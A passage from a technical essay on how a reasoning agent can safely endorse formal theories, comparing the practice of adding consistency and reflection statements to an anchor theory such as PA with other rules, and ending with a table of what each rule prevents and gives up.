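So far the agent has added each endorsement to the theory it endorses. It could instead add the endorsements to an anchor (a theory, such as PA, that it trusts on other grounds) and use T only as a source of proofs.

Adding an endorsement of T to an anchor theory, rather than to T itself, changes which endorsements are safe. If the anchor is PA, then PA + mCon(T) is sound exactly when mCon(T) is true, which means exactly when T is Σm-sound. The agent no longer needs grounds that reach one level higher, because the endorsement is never combined with T's false axioms. The clearest example is 1Con(V1), which destroys V1 when added to it but is harmless when added to PA.

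With m = 0, the agent needs only the consistency of T. PA + Con(T) proves every Π1 theorem of T, and PA already proves every true Σ1 sentence. The agent therefore loses only true theorems of T that are neither Σ1 nor Π1, such as the statement that a particular program halts on every input. An agent that acts only on what PA + Con(W) proves never pays for the search for a contradiction in ZFC and never accepts the offer on q.

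Stronger endorsements can carry an error from T into the anchor, as 1Con(W) and Rfn(W) do with ¬Con(ZFC), so the agent needs a record of which theory each endorsement is about. If it withdraws an axiom of T, it must also review every endorsement of a theory that contained the axiom. After a collapse in U0, the record lets the agent drop ¬Con(PA) before it changes the anchor.

Rules for endorsing less have little formal support. PA plus a true sentence is sound, and the rest of the safety argument follows from that. But the work on reasoners that withdraw axioms, such as Jeroslow's experimental logics, treats withdrawal in general and offers no tested procedure for deciding which reflection principles to withdraw along with an axiom.

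The choice of anchor has even less justification. Logicians have noticed that natural theories, meaning those that arise in mathematical practice, seem to form a single line when ranked by consistency strength. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* quotes John Steel's observation that strong natural set theories also do not diverge in their arithmetical consequences, even though some of them contradict one another about sets. W and the other flawed theories are artificial, and all known exceptions to the pattern involve theories that logicians built with self-reference or similar tricks.

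This gives an agent some reason to prefer natural theories as anchors. According to the survey, however, no one has a precise definition of "natural", and the pattern might be an illusion created by too few examples. Without a precise definition, an agent could not run the preference as a program. Agreement among theories also doesn't prove that they are right, since theories with a common source can share an error.

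The table compares the rules when the agent applies each one alone. For the level limit, it assumes that the agent's grounds are correct and reach one level above the endorsement.

| Rule | Errors it stops | Errors it lets through | True theorems it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add only mCon, and only to Σm+1-sound theories | collapse and drift | false theorems already in T | (m+1)Con(PA), for an agent that starts from PA |
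| Require a soundness proof in CT(S) | the flaws in every Uk, Vn and Mk | the false axioms of W and X, and drift from W | reflection for theories whose soundness CT(S) cannot prove |
| Follow only orderings proved well-founded | Turing's circles and false well-orderings, if the base theory is sound | collapse and drift in the finite rounds, and the reversed ordering in W | truths that need an ordering the agent cannot prove well-founded |
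| Add endorsements to PA instead of T | collapse of U0 under Con, collapse of V1 under 1Con, drift of W under Con | false endorsements such as 1Con(W) | theorems of T that the endorsement does not cover |
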